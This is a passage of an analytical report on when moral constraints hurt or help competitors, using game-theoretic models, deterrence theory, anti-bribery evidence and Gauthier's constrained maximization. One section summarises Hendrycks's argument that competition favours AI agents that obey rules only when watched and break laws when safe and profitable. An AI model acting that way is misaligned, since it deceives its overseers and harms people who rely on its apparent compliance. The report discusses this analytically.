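# When Moral Constraints Are a Handicap in Competition and When They Are an Asset

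## How a moral constraint can help or hurt a competitor

A moral constraint is a rule against certain actions, such as lying, breaking a promise or striking first, that holds no matter what the agent would gain by them. People, firms and armies hold such rules, and developers now write some into AI systems. When a party with such a rule competes against parties without one, it gives up moves that its rivals keep. But if the rivals know about the rule, they may also treat the party differently, by trusting it, trading with it, leaving it alone or taking advantage of it. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both worried about which effect is larger, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has since made the question precise enough for calculation. The answer depends heavily on features of the competition, such as whether one side's gain is the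 other's loss, whether the parties can see each other's rules and whether they expect to meet again.

The idea of a moral constraint comes from deontology, the family of moral theories that judge choices by something other than their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions forbid some choices however much good they would do, even when one wrongful act would prevent other people from committing several of the same kind. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) contrasts the traditional Catholic ban on ever intentionally killing an innocent person with views that let a constraint give way when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. The difference matters for a competitor because a rival who knows that a rule lapses in an emergency has to guess what will count as one.

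Whether a moral constraint is right, whether it disadvantages its holder on a given occasion, and whether it leaves its holder worse off overall are separate questions. A builder who will not hide a crack from a buyer gets less for that house. Over a career, the builder may still earn more than a similar but dishonest builder if buyers learn who is honest, or less if they never do. Neither result would settle whether hiding cracks is wrong.

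This report uses "handicap" and "asset" only for a constraint's overall effect. A constraint is a handicap if it leaves its holder with a smaller material payoff than an otherwise identical unconstrained party would get, and an asset if it leaves its holder with a larger one. Material payoff includes money, resources, power and survival. It excludes a clear conscience, which the builder may value greatly, because counting that would make almost any constraint look like an asset to whoever believes in it.

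### Own payoff and the gap to a rival

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Suppose two companies agree to swap research results. Each must decide whether to send real results (cooperate) or junk (defect) without seeing what the other does. In the table, the first number in each pair goes to the company choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
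| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company does better by sending junk, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also sends junk. So two companies that care only about payoffs both send junk and get 1 each, though they could have got 3 each by cooperating. If a moral rule forbids one of them to send junk, its self-interested partner still prefers 5 to 3, so the honest company gets 0 instead of 1. Announcing the rule does not help, since the partner was going to send junk anyway.

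One can score a competitor by its own payoff or by its lead over a rival. A company that gets 0 instead of 1 and falls 5 behind does worse on both measures, but in other cases the two can give different results. For example, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation triples each company's payoff but leaves the gap between them at zero.

The scores can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the honest company makes one swap with each of ten partners. Five are conditional cooperators, who cooperate when they expect the other side to do so, and five always defect. If everyone knew the company was free to cheat, all the swaps would end in junk and it would collect 10. If everyone knows that it cannot cheat, the conditional cooperators send real results, and the company collects 15 from them and nothing from the defectors. This raises its own payoff by half but puts it behind the defectors.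 In their swaps with each other, the company and the five defectors would each have collected 5 in total, but now the defectors collect 25 and the company 0. Ao and Wu (2026) derive a pattern of this kind in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, for people who delegate to AI agents that cannot defect.

Whether a competitor needs only to do well or must do better than its rivals depends on what happens to those who fall behind. A firm with loyal customers can do well with a payoff of 15 even if a rival makes 25. But in the models that Alger and Weibull (2018) survey in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a new type of agent invades a population when it earns a higher average material payoff than the existing type, so a high payoff does not protect the existing type from a new one that earns more.

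Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, makes a related distinction between mutual waste and losing ground to a rival. In an arms race, both sides end up poorer than they would be with smaller arsenals, even if neither falls behind, so both have a reason to agree to stop. If one party loses ground to a rival without such waste, the rival may have no reason to agree to anything. Carlsmith treats this second problem as the harder one and lists deontological constraints among its possible causes.

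### What a constraint gives up and what it brings in

Moral constraints are more likely to help when one side goes first. In the one-sided trust game, a truster decides whether to rely on a trustee, for example by paying in advance. If the truster doesn't pay, there is no deal and each gets 1. If the truster pays and the trustee delivers, each gets 3. If the truster pays and the trustee doesn't deliver, the truster gets 0 and the trustee gets 5.

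A trustee who cares only about payoffs will keep the money, since 5 is more than 3. A truster who foresees this will not pay, since 1 is more than 0, so both end up with 1. But if the trustee cannot cheat and the truster knows it, the truster pays and the trustee gets 3.

It helps to split the effect of a constraint in two. The *option loss* is what the constrained party forgoes by not taking the barred action, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. The *response effect* is what it gains or loses because others act differently towards it. The accounting rule is then:

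**net effect = response effect − option loss**

The rule follows from adding and subtracting one term. Write V(free, r₀) for the payoff of an unconstrained party, where r₀ is how others treat such a party, and V(bound, r₁) for the payoff of a constrained party under the treatment r₁ that it receives. The difference between them is

V(bound, r₁) − V(free, r₀) = [V(bound, r₁) − V(bound, r₀)] − [V(free, r₀) − V(bound, r₀)].

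The left-hand bracket is the response effect and the right-hand bracket the option loss. The shared term, V(bound, r₀), is what a constrained party would get if others treated it like anybody else, and it cancels. Applied to a trustee with a rule against keeping the money, this gives three quite different answers:

| Truster | Free trustee gets | Constrained trustee gets | Response effect | Option loss | Net effect |
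|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary, sees the constraint | 1 | 3 | +2 | 0 | **+2** |
| Wary, does not see it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Would have trusted anyway | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | **−2** |

The trustee is the same in every row. If a wary truster can see the trustee's rule of honesty, the rule makes the deal possible. If a wary truster cannot see it, there is no deal, and the trustee has no chance to act honestly. If the truster would have paid anybody, an honest trustee just returns money that a cheat would have kept.

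At these payoffs, the rule benefits a trustee who meets all kinds of trusters if the wary ones who can see it outnumber those who would trust anyone. If the payoff from cheating rises from 5 to 9, the honest trustee gives up 6 instead of 2 with each credulous truster, so the rule benefits him only if there are more than three wary, well-informed trusters for every credulous one.

How the total splits depends on when we start measuring. In the top row the option loss is 0 because a free trustee facing a wary truster never gets the chance to cheat. If we measure instead from the moment the money arrives, the honest trustee gives up 2 (5 less 3), while the truster's decision to pay was worth 4 (5 less 1), so the total is still +2. Perhaps keeping a promise so often feels like pure loss because the person who made it already has the benefit by the time the temptation comes.

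### The case for flexibility

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour agents with weak constraints. He imagines companies increasingly handing their business to AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught when the fines are no larger than the profits. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it does better because it breaks the law when doing so is safe and profitable. Companies adopt whatever works best, so the weaker constraint spreads.

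The best choice from a larger set of options is never worse than the best choice from a smaller one, as long as nobody responds to which options are available. Alger and Weibull state the evolutionary version: where an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice, material self-interest outdoes any type that behaves differently, provided the agents perceive their situation accurately. The response effect is zero in this case, so the constraint's only effect is the loss of options.

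Hendrycks's argument does not require others to be so passive, however. A flexible agent can notice when it is being watched and behave well then, which Hendrycks calls "smart restraint". He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished predatory behaviour for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because predatory people mostly behave themselves when they might get caught. Volkswagen's emissions software similarly ran the engine cleanly during official tests and less cleanly on the road. In the trust game, an agent that passes for honest benefits from the response effect, because the wary truster pays it, and still has the option of keeping the payment. It makes 5, while the honest trustee makes 3.

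Hume's "sensible knave" obeys the general rules of justice and cheats only when it is safe. Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, reads Hume as reluctantly conceding that such conduct can be rational for a clever, selfish person who feels no aversion to it. Hobbes, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, argues against a cruder cheat, who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive his confederates. Nobody can survive alone in a state of war, so everyone needs confederates, and such a man can join them only "by the error of them that receive him". This seems right about open cheats, but it leaves room for concealed ones to succeed, since people do make such errors. How many they make depends on how well they can detect a constraint or its absence.

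Hendrycks adds that reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer the other, a limit that even good detection would not remove. An AI far more capable than any human might gain little from human goodwill. In that case, the response effect of treating humans well would be small, even if they could plainly see how the AI treated them.

### Why fewer options can be worth more

The longer-menu argument fails when others can see the menu and base their own choices on it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains that in a bargain "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him.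 The seller can see this and, unless he is spiteful, accepts $16,000. The buyer has saved up to $4,000 by making some of his own options worse. If the seller cannot see the bet, Schelling notes, it is a "needless surrender of flexibility".

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested in a laboratory whether binding oneself helps in bargaining. One player proposed a split of 12 euros and the other accepted or refused; a refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A purely self-interested responder should demand 10 euros, since a proposer who doesn't meet the demand gets only 2. Real responders demanded roughly half, but still did better than in the ordinary game, where proposers kept the larger share. In late rounds with commitment, nearly all the available money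 reached the players, while rejections continued to waste some of it in the ordinary game. Commitment therefore helped responders, though less than the theory predicts. The rules of the game enforced these commitments, so the experiment doesn't show whether proposers would have believed a responder bound only by conscience.

Schelling's account of promises is closer to morality than the house buyer's bet, which puts pressure on the other side. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Being sued can hurt a company, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling also distinguished the trust game from the prisoner's dilemma by the order of moves. In the trust game, the parties move in turn, so one side's binding promise is enough, because the other can then safely go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, they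 move at the same time, so both must be able to bind themselves.

Carlsmith, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that an agent with good values can copy whatever a ruthless competitor does and so need not fall behind. A moral constraint against lying breaks this assumption, because the good agent cannot copy a competitor's lies. Copying also fails in the other direction. A party that keeps the option of lying can imitate one that has given it up, and may fool people, but it cannot truthfully promise not to lie.

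A flexible agent can sign a contract or post a bond when a particular deal calls for one and stay free the rest of the time. This would be better than a standing moral rule if binding oneself were always easy, but Schelling thought that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the devices they use are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Some promises are also very hard to police, such as an employee's promise not to steal from inventory. A moral rule adds the most in these cases, if the employer has some way of knowing that the employee holds it.

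Schelling's argument shows only that giving up options can help a competitor, not that the options morality rules out are the ones to give up. By the same reasoning, workers should bind themselves to a mutually ruinous strike over a few cents an hour if the employer will back down.

### Starting harm, breaking promises and retaliating

A rule against breaking promises makes others more willing to deal, since they can pay first and expect delivery. A rule against harming others first gives neighbours less reason to arm or to attack out of fear. A rule against retaliating makes it less risky to harm whoever follows it. People often call all three "being moral", and a competitor who adopts them together may lose through the third what it gains through the first two.

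*Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Myerson, 2018) gives a formula that shows how differently a rule against starting harm and a rule against retaliating affect deterrence. A threat deters in proportion to the chance that a country would carry it out if provoked, minus the chance that it would do the same thing unprovoked. Suppose a country's neighbours see an 80 per cent chance that it would attack them if provoked and a 30 per cent chance that it would attack them unprovoked. Not provoking it then lowers their risk by 50 percentage points. A believable rule against starting harm cuts the 30 to zero and raises the difference to 80. A rule against retaliating cuts the 80 to 30, and the difference disappears. A pacifist country that holds both rules also has a difference of zero, because its neighbours are safe however they behave.

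Keeping promises can change both numbers. A country that has sworn to answer an attack and to leave peaceful neighbours alone, and that never breaks its word, raises the 80 towards 100 and lowers the 30 towards zero. This is useful because, as Schelling points out, nobody would want to carry out many threats once they have failed. But a country that also refuses to lie cannot bluff.

The Hungarian uprising of 1956 shows how a ban on retaliating would weaken a state's ability to deter its rivals. According to Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, Western governments stayed out because Soviet leaders were likely enough to react with force that Hungary did not seem worth the risk, even though those governments did not believe that the Soviet Union was stronger or that a war would hurt the West more. If Soviet leaders had been known to follow a rule against retaliating, their army would have been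 a much weaker deterrent.

The value of each rule also depends on who holds it. Myerson observes that weak countries have more trouble convincing others that they would fight, while powerful countries have more trouble convincing others that they would hold back. A believable refusal to strike first is therefore most valuable to the strong, because their neighbours have the most to fear from them, and a moral objection to retaliating is most dangerous to the weak, because others already doubt that they would fight.

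## When one side's gain is the other's loss

The honest trustee in the trust game came out ahead because there was a deal that made both sides better off. A zero-sum contest has no such deals, since whatever one side gains the other loses. So when only two parties are competing, a moral constraint that a competent rival knows about can be harmless or a handicap, but never an asset.

### Why removing an option cannot help

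A player's guarantee is the highest average payoff it can be sure of, however the other side plays. To find it, take each strategy open to the player, including strategies that pick between moves at random, and work out the worst result the rival could inflict on it. The guarantee is the best of these worst results. Three steps show that barring a move cannot raise it:

1. Barring a move removes every strategy that ever uses it and adds no new ones.
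2. Each remaining strategy has the same worst result as before, because the rival's moves have not changed.
3. The highest number on a shortened list cannot be higher than the highest number on the full list.

If P is the full set of strategies, P′ the set without the barred move, and u(p, q) the player's payoff when it plays p and the rival plays q, then

max over p in P′ of min over q of u(p, q) ≤ max over p in P of min over q of u(p, q).

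This is true of any game, zero-sum or not. The trustee's guarantee is 1 with or without a rule of honesty, because the truster can always refuse to pay. But a trustee with a visible rule gets 3, because the truster also gains by paying. In a zero-sum game, the rival gains only when the player loses, so it has no reason to let the player have more than the guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the rival in such a game can always prevent the player from getting more. Against a competent rival, a player therefore gets only its guarantee, and anything that lowers the guarantee lowers the payoff.

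Barring a move doesn't hurt a player who has at least one best strategy that never uses it, because that strategy is still available and guarantees as much as before.

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at once. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The first player's only optimal strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which averages 0 whatever the second player does. If a rule forbids the first player to show tails, a second player who knows this will show tails every time, and the value of the game to the first player falls from 0 to −1.

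Against a rival who still mixes heads and tails equally, showing heads every time also averages 0, so the accounting rule gives an option loss of zero. The whole loss is a response effect, because it occurs only when the rival learns of the rule and exploits it. A poker player who never bluffs has the same problem. Opponents who know this fold whenever he raises, so he wins little with his good hands. A player with such a rule should therefore keep it secret, unlike the trustee, who wanted everyone to know about his.

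Suppose the first player in matching pennies has a third move, snatching the other player's coin, which always ends with the snatcher paying the other player 2. No best strategy includes snatching, so a rule against it leaves the game's value at 0. A rule against laying down tails with the left hand is also harmless if the player can still use the right.

The proof assumes that players use their options well. A rule could still help a gambler who would otherwise bluff too often.

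### Wars, bystanders and allies

Few real contests are strictly zero-sum. Two states cannot both own the same province, but both lose by fighting over it, because war kills people, costs money and often wrecks the province. Suppose the province is worth 10, each side has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 2 from the fighting itself. Each can then expect 3 from war (half of 10, less 2), so any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 3 is better for both. The lecture *Rationalist Theories of War* starts from the puzzle of why political communities fail to resolve such conflicts without fighting. One possible reason is that neither side trusts the other to respect the division. In that case, a state known to keep its word could benefit from that constraint, even though the two sides disagree about every mile of the border.

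Third parties can also take sides. Suppose two evenly matched large states, A and B, compete for a prize of 6, so each can expect 3. A small state, C, could decide the contest by joining one of them, but the winner would hold the prize, so C would have to rely on a promise of a share. If both large states break promises when it suits them, C stays out and gets nothing. If C knows that A keeps its promises, A can promise it 2. C then joins A, which wins and keeps 4, and B gets nothing.

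The payoffs add up to 6 in every case, so nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A's rule is still an asset. It raises A's payoff by 1 because A and C can gain together at B's expense, so the proof for two players does not apply to three.

A's advantage depends on B's bad faith, however. If C trusted both large states, they would bid against each other for its help. The loser would get nothing, so each would raise its offer until it had promised C nearly the whole prize. A and B would then both do worse than if C trusted neither.

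### When a party cares about the gap

A deal that benefits both sides can still look like a loss to a party that wants to stay ahead. Suppose each party values its own payoff minus k times its rival's. A party with k = 0 is indifferent to how its rival does, and a party with k = 1 cares only about the gap between them. If their payoffs are x and y, the two valuations add up to

(x − ky) + (y − kx) = (1 − k)(x + y).

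As k rises to 1, this total shrinks to zero whatever the parties do, so the game becomes zero-sum in the terms that matter to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains 2(1 − k) when both switch from defecting to cooperating, while a side that cheats a cooperator gains 2 + 3k more than it would by cooperating. A higher k therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain between parties that meet repeatedly.

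Honesty in the trust game likewise loses its value if the truster is also a rival. The last column of the table shows how many wary trusters who can see the trustee's rule are needed to make up for one who would have trusted anybody.

| k | Gain from honesty with a wary truster | Loss from honesty with a credulous truster | Wary trusters needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
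| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | No number is enough |

The trustee's material payoffs are the same in every row, and only k, the weight on the rival's payoff, changes. But a party may have good material reasons for a high k if its rival could use a lead now to take something from it later. In the extreme case, the leader gets the whole prize.

Scholars of international relations have argued over how often states think like this. Realists, who stress that no authority stands above states to protect them, hold that states often fail to cooperate because they fear a rival will gain more. The realist Joseph Grieco gave each state a coefficient for its sensitivity to gaps in payoffs. Under the formula above, a state would refuse a deal that brings it 2 and its rival 4 if k were greater than one half.

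Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that such concerns impede cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still if there are more than two competitors. Suppose a state cares only about its lead over the average of all the others. If there are only two states, the deal above puts it 2 further behind. If there are five, the rival's gain of 4 raises the average of the other four by only 1, so the state's own gain of 2 improves its position relative to that average by 1.

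The three main participants debated the issue in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco had objected to. Powell asked what circumstances make states act as if k, their sensitivity to relative gains, were high. A rival's gains are dangerous if war does little damage to those who wage it, because the rival can then turn extra wealth into a successful attack, but they matter less if war would be ruinous. Powell's approach seems the most useful for judging moral constraints, because it suggests looking at what a rival could do with its gains before assuming that a contest is zero-sum.

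When a dispute is over dividing a fixed good, however, one side's gain is the other's loss whatever their attitudes. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of a dispute between India and China, in which accepting the status quo was a relative loss for India regardless of any goodwill that followed. Two countries can have such a dispute while trading profitably, so a reputation for honesty might hurt a country in the dispute but help it in trade.

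### Bidding against firms that bribe

Bidding for a government contract comes close to a two-party zero-sum contest, because only one firm can win. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American firms to bribe foreign officials, and for two decades most of their rivals faced no such rule. *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (D'Souza, 2009) reports that many other rich countries, including Germany and France, allowed such bribes and made them tax-deductible. The American law relied on fear of prosecution rather than conscience, but it discouraged an action that many people's consciences forbid, so its history gives some idea of how much a one-sided constraint handicaps a competitor.

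Arbatskaya and Mialon (2017), in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on Competitiveness*, modelled an American and a foreign firm competing for one contract. Each can improve its chances through productive investment or through bribes, and the official in charge puts a weight α, between 0 and 1, on the bribes. If the firms are otherwise equal and the ban multiplies the American firm's cost of bribing by m, its chance of winning is

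1 / (1 + m^α).

If the ban makes bribing four times as expensive, the American firm's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 47 per cent when α is 0.1, to 33 per cent when α is 0.5 and to 22 per cent when α is 0.9. If the American firm was the favourite, the ban makes the contest closer and the foreign firm bribes more. If the American firm was behind, the ban makes the contest more lopsided and both firms invest less in the work itself. A ban on both firms reduces both firms' bribes and, if they are otherwise equal, returns each firm's chance of winning to 50 per cent.

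The contract is zero-sum between the bidders, but bribes reduce their combined payoff because the money goes to the official. Suppose two equally good firms face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with bribing as defection. If both bribe, each gets 1. Banning only one from bribing lowers its payoff to 0, while banning both raises each firm's payoff to 3.

The early evidence on the one-sided ban is mixed. *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* (1981) reports a survey by the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, of 250 companies drawn at random from the 1,000 largest American industrial firms. Over 30 per cent of respondents with foreign business reported losing some of it because of the act, though most respondents reported little or no effect. Almost all those with losses said that the act had discouraged foreign buyers and agents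 from dealing with them, so the constraint drove customers away because it was visible to them. But these were the impressions of companies that had reason to complain, and American exports had risen since the act, though a Commerce Department official attributed the rise to other factors, such as a cheaper dollar.

Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, used measures of business activity instead of opinions. Four indicators of American business in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977, and Hines concluded that the act had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important. But Arbatskaya and Mialon's review cites one study that found American investors avoided corrupt countries no more than investors from other rich countries did, and another that found they avoided such countries only after other countries had adopted bans. D'Souza adds that the early studies often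 did not control for global shocks such as the 1970s oil crisis.

The US government also barely enforced the ban at first. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, counts 40 cases between 1977 and 1996 and argues that officials held back to limit the competitive harm to American firms. The early studies may therefore understate what a firm would have lost by refusing every bribe.

Some American companies, notably General Electric, responded by pressing for their rivals to face the same rule. Other exporting countries were afraid to go first, so the convention they negotiated in 1997 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, would take effect only after five of its ten largest exporters had ratified it. American prosecutors then became much more active, bringing 428 cases between 1997 and 2016. By Brewster's count, foreign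 companies paid seven of the ten largest penalties. According to survey figures in Corporate Compliance Insights' *U.S. Companies Are Losing Out on Deals to Corrupt Competitors*, the share of American companies that said they had lost out to corrupt competitors fell from 44 per cent in 2006 to 24 per cent in 2015.

The convention did not bind every country, so firms from its member countries now had the problem that American firms had faced alone. D'Souza used trade between 143 exporting and 155 importing countries to compare each exporter's sales to more and less corrupt countries before and after its ban. Exports to a country about as corrupt as Croatia fell by 5.6 per cent relative to exports to one like Italy. The relative fall was 13.1 per cent for standardised goods, for which a corrupt official can easily find another supplier, and only 3.3 per cent for specialised ones. The effect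 was not statistically significant for Scandinavian exporters. If they had rarely bribed anyway, this resembles the rule against snatching coins, which did not hurt the player because it barred a move the player was not using. D'Souza had no data on bribes and could not tell how much of the lost trade went to firms that still paid them.

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, studied bribery directly, collecting 1,445 alleged cross-border cases from 2000 to 2019. Because a country that polices its own firms strictly will uncover more of their bribes, they analyzed only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the firm's home country. They compared firms whose home countries had entered the stricter stage of the convention's enforcement that began in 2010 with firms whose home countries had not.

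Where the two groups competed little, bribery by the bound firms fell by an amount roughly equal to the previous average level of bribery. In the one-third of markets where they competed most, the gap between the groups widened by nearly three times that amount. If the bound firms cut back equally everywhere, their unbound rivals must have increased their bribery in those markets by almost twice as much as the bound firms reduced theirs. That assumption is hard to check, and the data include only detected bribes, but the pattern fits a contest in which one side takes up the options the other gives up.

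President Trump, who had called the American ban "a horrible law" in 2012, announced a pause in its enforcement early in his second term, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025). Crippa and colleagues instead recommend binding more countries to such rules. In the payoffs above, dropping the rule raises a constrained firm's payoff from 0 to 1, while extending the rule to its rival raises it to 3. Extending the rule is better for the constrained firm, but the rival's government would have to agree, and the rival's payoff would fall from the 5 it makes as the only briber to 3.

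## When others can see the constraint

Anyone could look up the American ban on foreign bribes, so buyers and rivals knew what American firms could not do, but a person's conscience is harder to observe. In the trust game, a rule of honesty raised a trustee's payoff by 2 if a wary truster could see the rule, and by nothing if the truster could not. Most real trusters have partial information, such as a reference or a first impression, so whether honesty benefits the trustee depends on whether that information is good enough.

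### How much detection is enough

Suppose a truster has a chance p of learning whether a trustee is honest before deciding whether to pay, and otherwise learns nothing. A truster who learns this pays honest trustees and refuses dishonest ones. Paying a trustee of unknown type brings the truster 3 if he is honest and 0 if he is not, which averages 3h if a share h of all trustees are honest. Refusing brings 1, so trusters pay trustees of unknown type only if at least one third of all trustees are honest.

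When fewer than a third of trustees are honest, an honest trustee makes 3 if the truster recognises him as honest and 1 otherwise. If p is the probability that the truster recognises a trustee's type, he averages 1 + 2p. A dishonest trustee gets 1, so honesty is an asset whenever p is above zero. When more than a third are honest, trusters pay anyone they haven't recognised as dishonest. An honest trustee then always makes 3, while a dishonest one makes 5 if he escapes detection and 1 if he doesn't, an average of 5 − 4p. Honesty is therefore an asset in this case only if p is more than one half.

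| Share of honest trustees | Honest trustee gets | Dishonest trustee gets | Response effect | Option loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one third | 1 + 2p | 1 | 2p | 0 | **2p** |
| Over one third | 3 | 5 − 4p | 2p | 2(1 − p) | **4p − 2** |

The two rows have the same response effect and differ only in the option loss. A cheat who turns honest gives something up only where people trust strangers, and there he loses 2 whenever a truster would have failed to catch him.

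Visibility therefore matters most to an honest trustee where trust is scarce. Perfect detection raises his payoff there from 1 to 3. In a trusting population he already makes 3, so detection only cuts the cheats' payoff, from 5 to 1. An honest merchant would pay to prove his honesty in a town full of swindlers, but in an honest town he would rather leave others to pay for catching swindlers, since he gains nothing from it.

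A larger gain from cheating means detection must be more reliable for honesty to be the better strategy, but only where trust is common. If cheating yields 9 instead of 5, detection has to succeed more than three quarters of the time for honesty to be the better strategy in a trusting population.

If the type that earns more spreads, mediocre detection can support an honest minority. When p is 30 per cent, honest trustees earn 1.6 and cheats earn 1 while honest trustees are rare. Once honest trustees make up more than a third of the population, they earn 3 and cheats earn 3.8, so the honest share settles at about one third. When p is above 50 per cent, honest trustees earn more than cheats at any share and can take over the population.

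### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

An honest trustee runs no risk, because he acts after the truster has paid. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides act at once, and a company that always sends real results may get junk in return. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a more guarded constraint. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, if the terms are roughly fair, and defects against everyone else. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever brings him the most, given what he expects others to do.

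*Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out the reasoning that Gauthier wanted to refute. If half of your partners will cooperate and half will defect, straightforward maximization brings 5 or 1, an average of 3, while constrained maximization brings 3 or 1, an average of 2. Gauthier replied that this calculation assumes the straightforward maximizer will find cooperative partners he could not have. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate, so if everyone's disposition is visible, a straightforward maximizer gets 1 from everybody, while constrained maximizers still average 2. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) points out that the constrained maximizer's advantage comes from the opportunities she gets, not from what she does with them.

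Real people are not transparent. Gauthier called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with less than certainty but better than by guessing. Let h now be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, s the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and f the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one who has recognised her. Everyone can count on the 1 that comes from mutual defection. A constrained maximizer gains 2 more when she cooperates with one of her own kind, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer fools her, so she expects

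1 + 2hs − (1 − h)f.

A straightforward maximizer gains 4 whenever he fools a constrained one, so he expects

1 + 4hf.

The constraint pays if the first expression is larger, which is the case when

s/f > 2 + (1 − h)/(2h).

Gauthier's own condition reduces to this one at these payoffs. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers do better only if they are more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by straightforward maximizers. If those chances are 80 and 20 per cent, constrained maximizers average 1.7 and straightforward maximizers 1.4. If they are 60 and 30 per cent, straightforward maximizers do better, averaging 1.6 to the constrained maximizers' 1.45.

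The required ratio never falls below 2, because someone gains twice as much by fooling a cooperator as by cooperating with one. It rises to 6.5 if only a tenth of the population is constrained. Being rare hurts a constrained maximizer, though it helped the honest trustee. The trustee can do business with trusters who care only about money, as long as they can see that he is honest, but a constrained maximizer can gain only from other constrained maximizers. The rarer they are, the more often she meets people who try to fool her.

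Gauthier added that a person known to accept any deal better than none will get poor offers, so she should cooperate only on nearly fair terms. He said she should also work at telling sincere people from insincere ones. If she neglects this skill and others exploit her, Gauthier would blame the neglect, not the constraint.

### Objections to Gauthier's argument

The formula treats h as given. This suits a newcomer joining a population whose members have already settled their dispositions, but it is less suitable for two people who are each still choosing a disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational actors are both making this choice, Franssen finds that both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

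By this formula, the first person to become constrained expects 1 − f, which is less than the 1 she had before. Even if recognition is four times as likely as being fooled, the constraint is advantageous only once a fifth of the population has adopted it. A population of straightforward maximizers can therefore persist even when everyone would be better off in a constrained one.

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, also asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on one's own. If I choose my disposition by treating yours as fixed, I overlook a disadvantage of becoming straightforward if that would lead you to do the same, and a disadvantage of becoming constrained if that would tempt you to become a cheat.

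Sobel also denies that a disposition is rational just because it benefits the person who has it. Someone might be sure that only people who do not want wealth get it. By Gauthier's standard, wanting wealth would then be irrational, but Sobel thinks that person could sensibly keep wanting it for what it makes possible. This objection doesn't affect the calculation of who ends up richer.

One of Sobel's examples shows that a constraint can be an asset even to players who cannot exclude a free rider. In a dilemma with three players, one always defects and the other two are constrained maximizers. Each of the two gets 3 by cooperating and would get 2 if all three defected. If either gave up the constraint, the other would stop cooperating too, so both do better by keeping it.

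Gauthier's condition also leaves out what people know about each other's ability to recognise honesty. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, argues that this ability must be common knowledge. I will cooperate with you only if I expect you to cooperate, and that depends on whether you have recognised me as honest and whether you think I have recognised you. Two honest people who can each recognise the other's honesty may still both defect if neither knows how perceptive the other is.

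People can also detect an action rather than a disposition. *Translucent Players* (2014) models players who think that a change of plan may leak out before they act. Suppose a company intends to send real results and expects its partner to do the same. If it switches to junk, the partner has a chance d of noticing in time and switching too. Switching then brings an average of 5 − 4d, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating if d is more than one half. The threshold is the same as in a trusting population, but here it gives even a company with no scruples a reason to cooperate. A moral rule would add nothing, since the unconstrained company behaves identically. McClennen makes the same point about a dilemma in which both players can keep revising their announced choices until neither wants to change. A constrained maximizer in such a game is only a straightforward one "in a more effective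 guise".

### Programs that read each other

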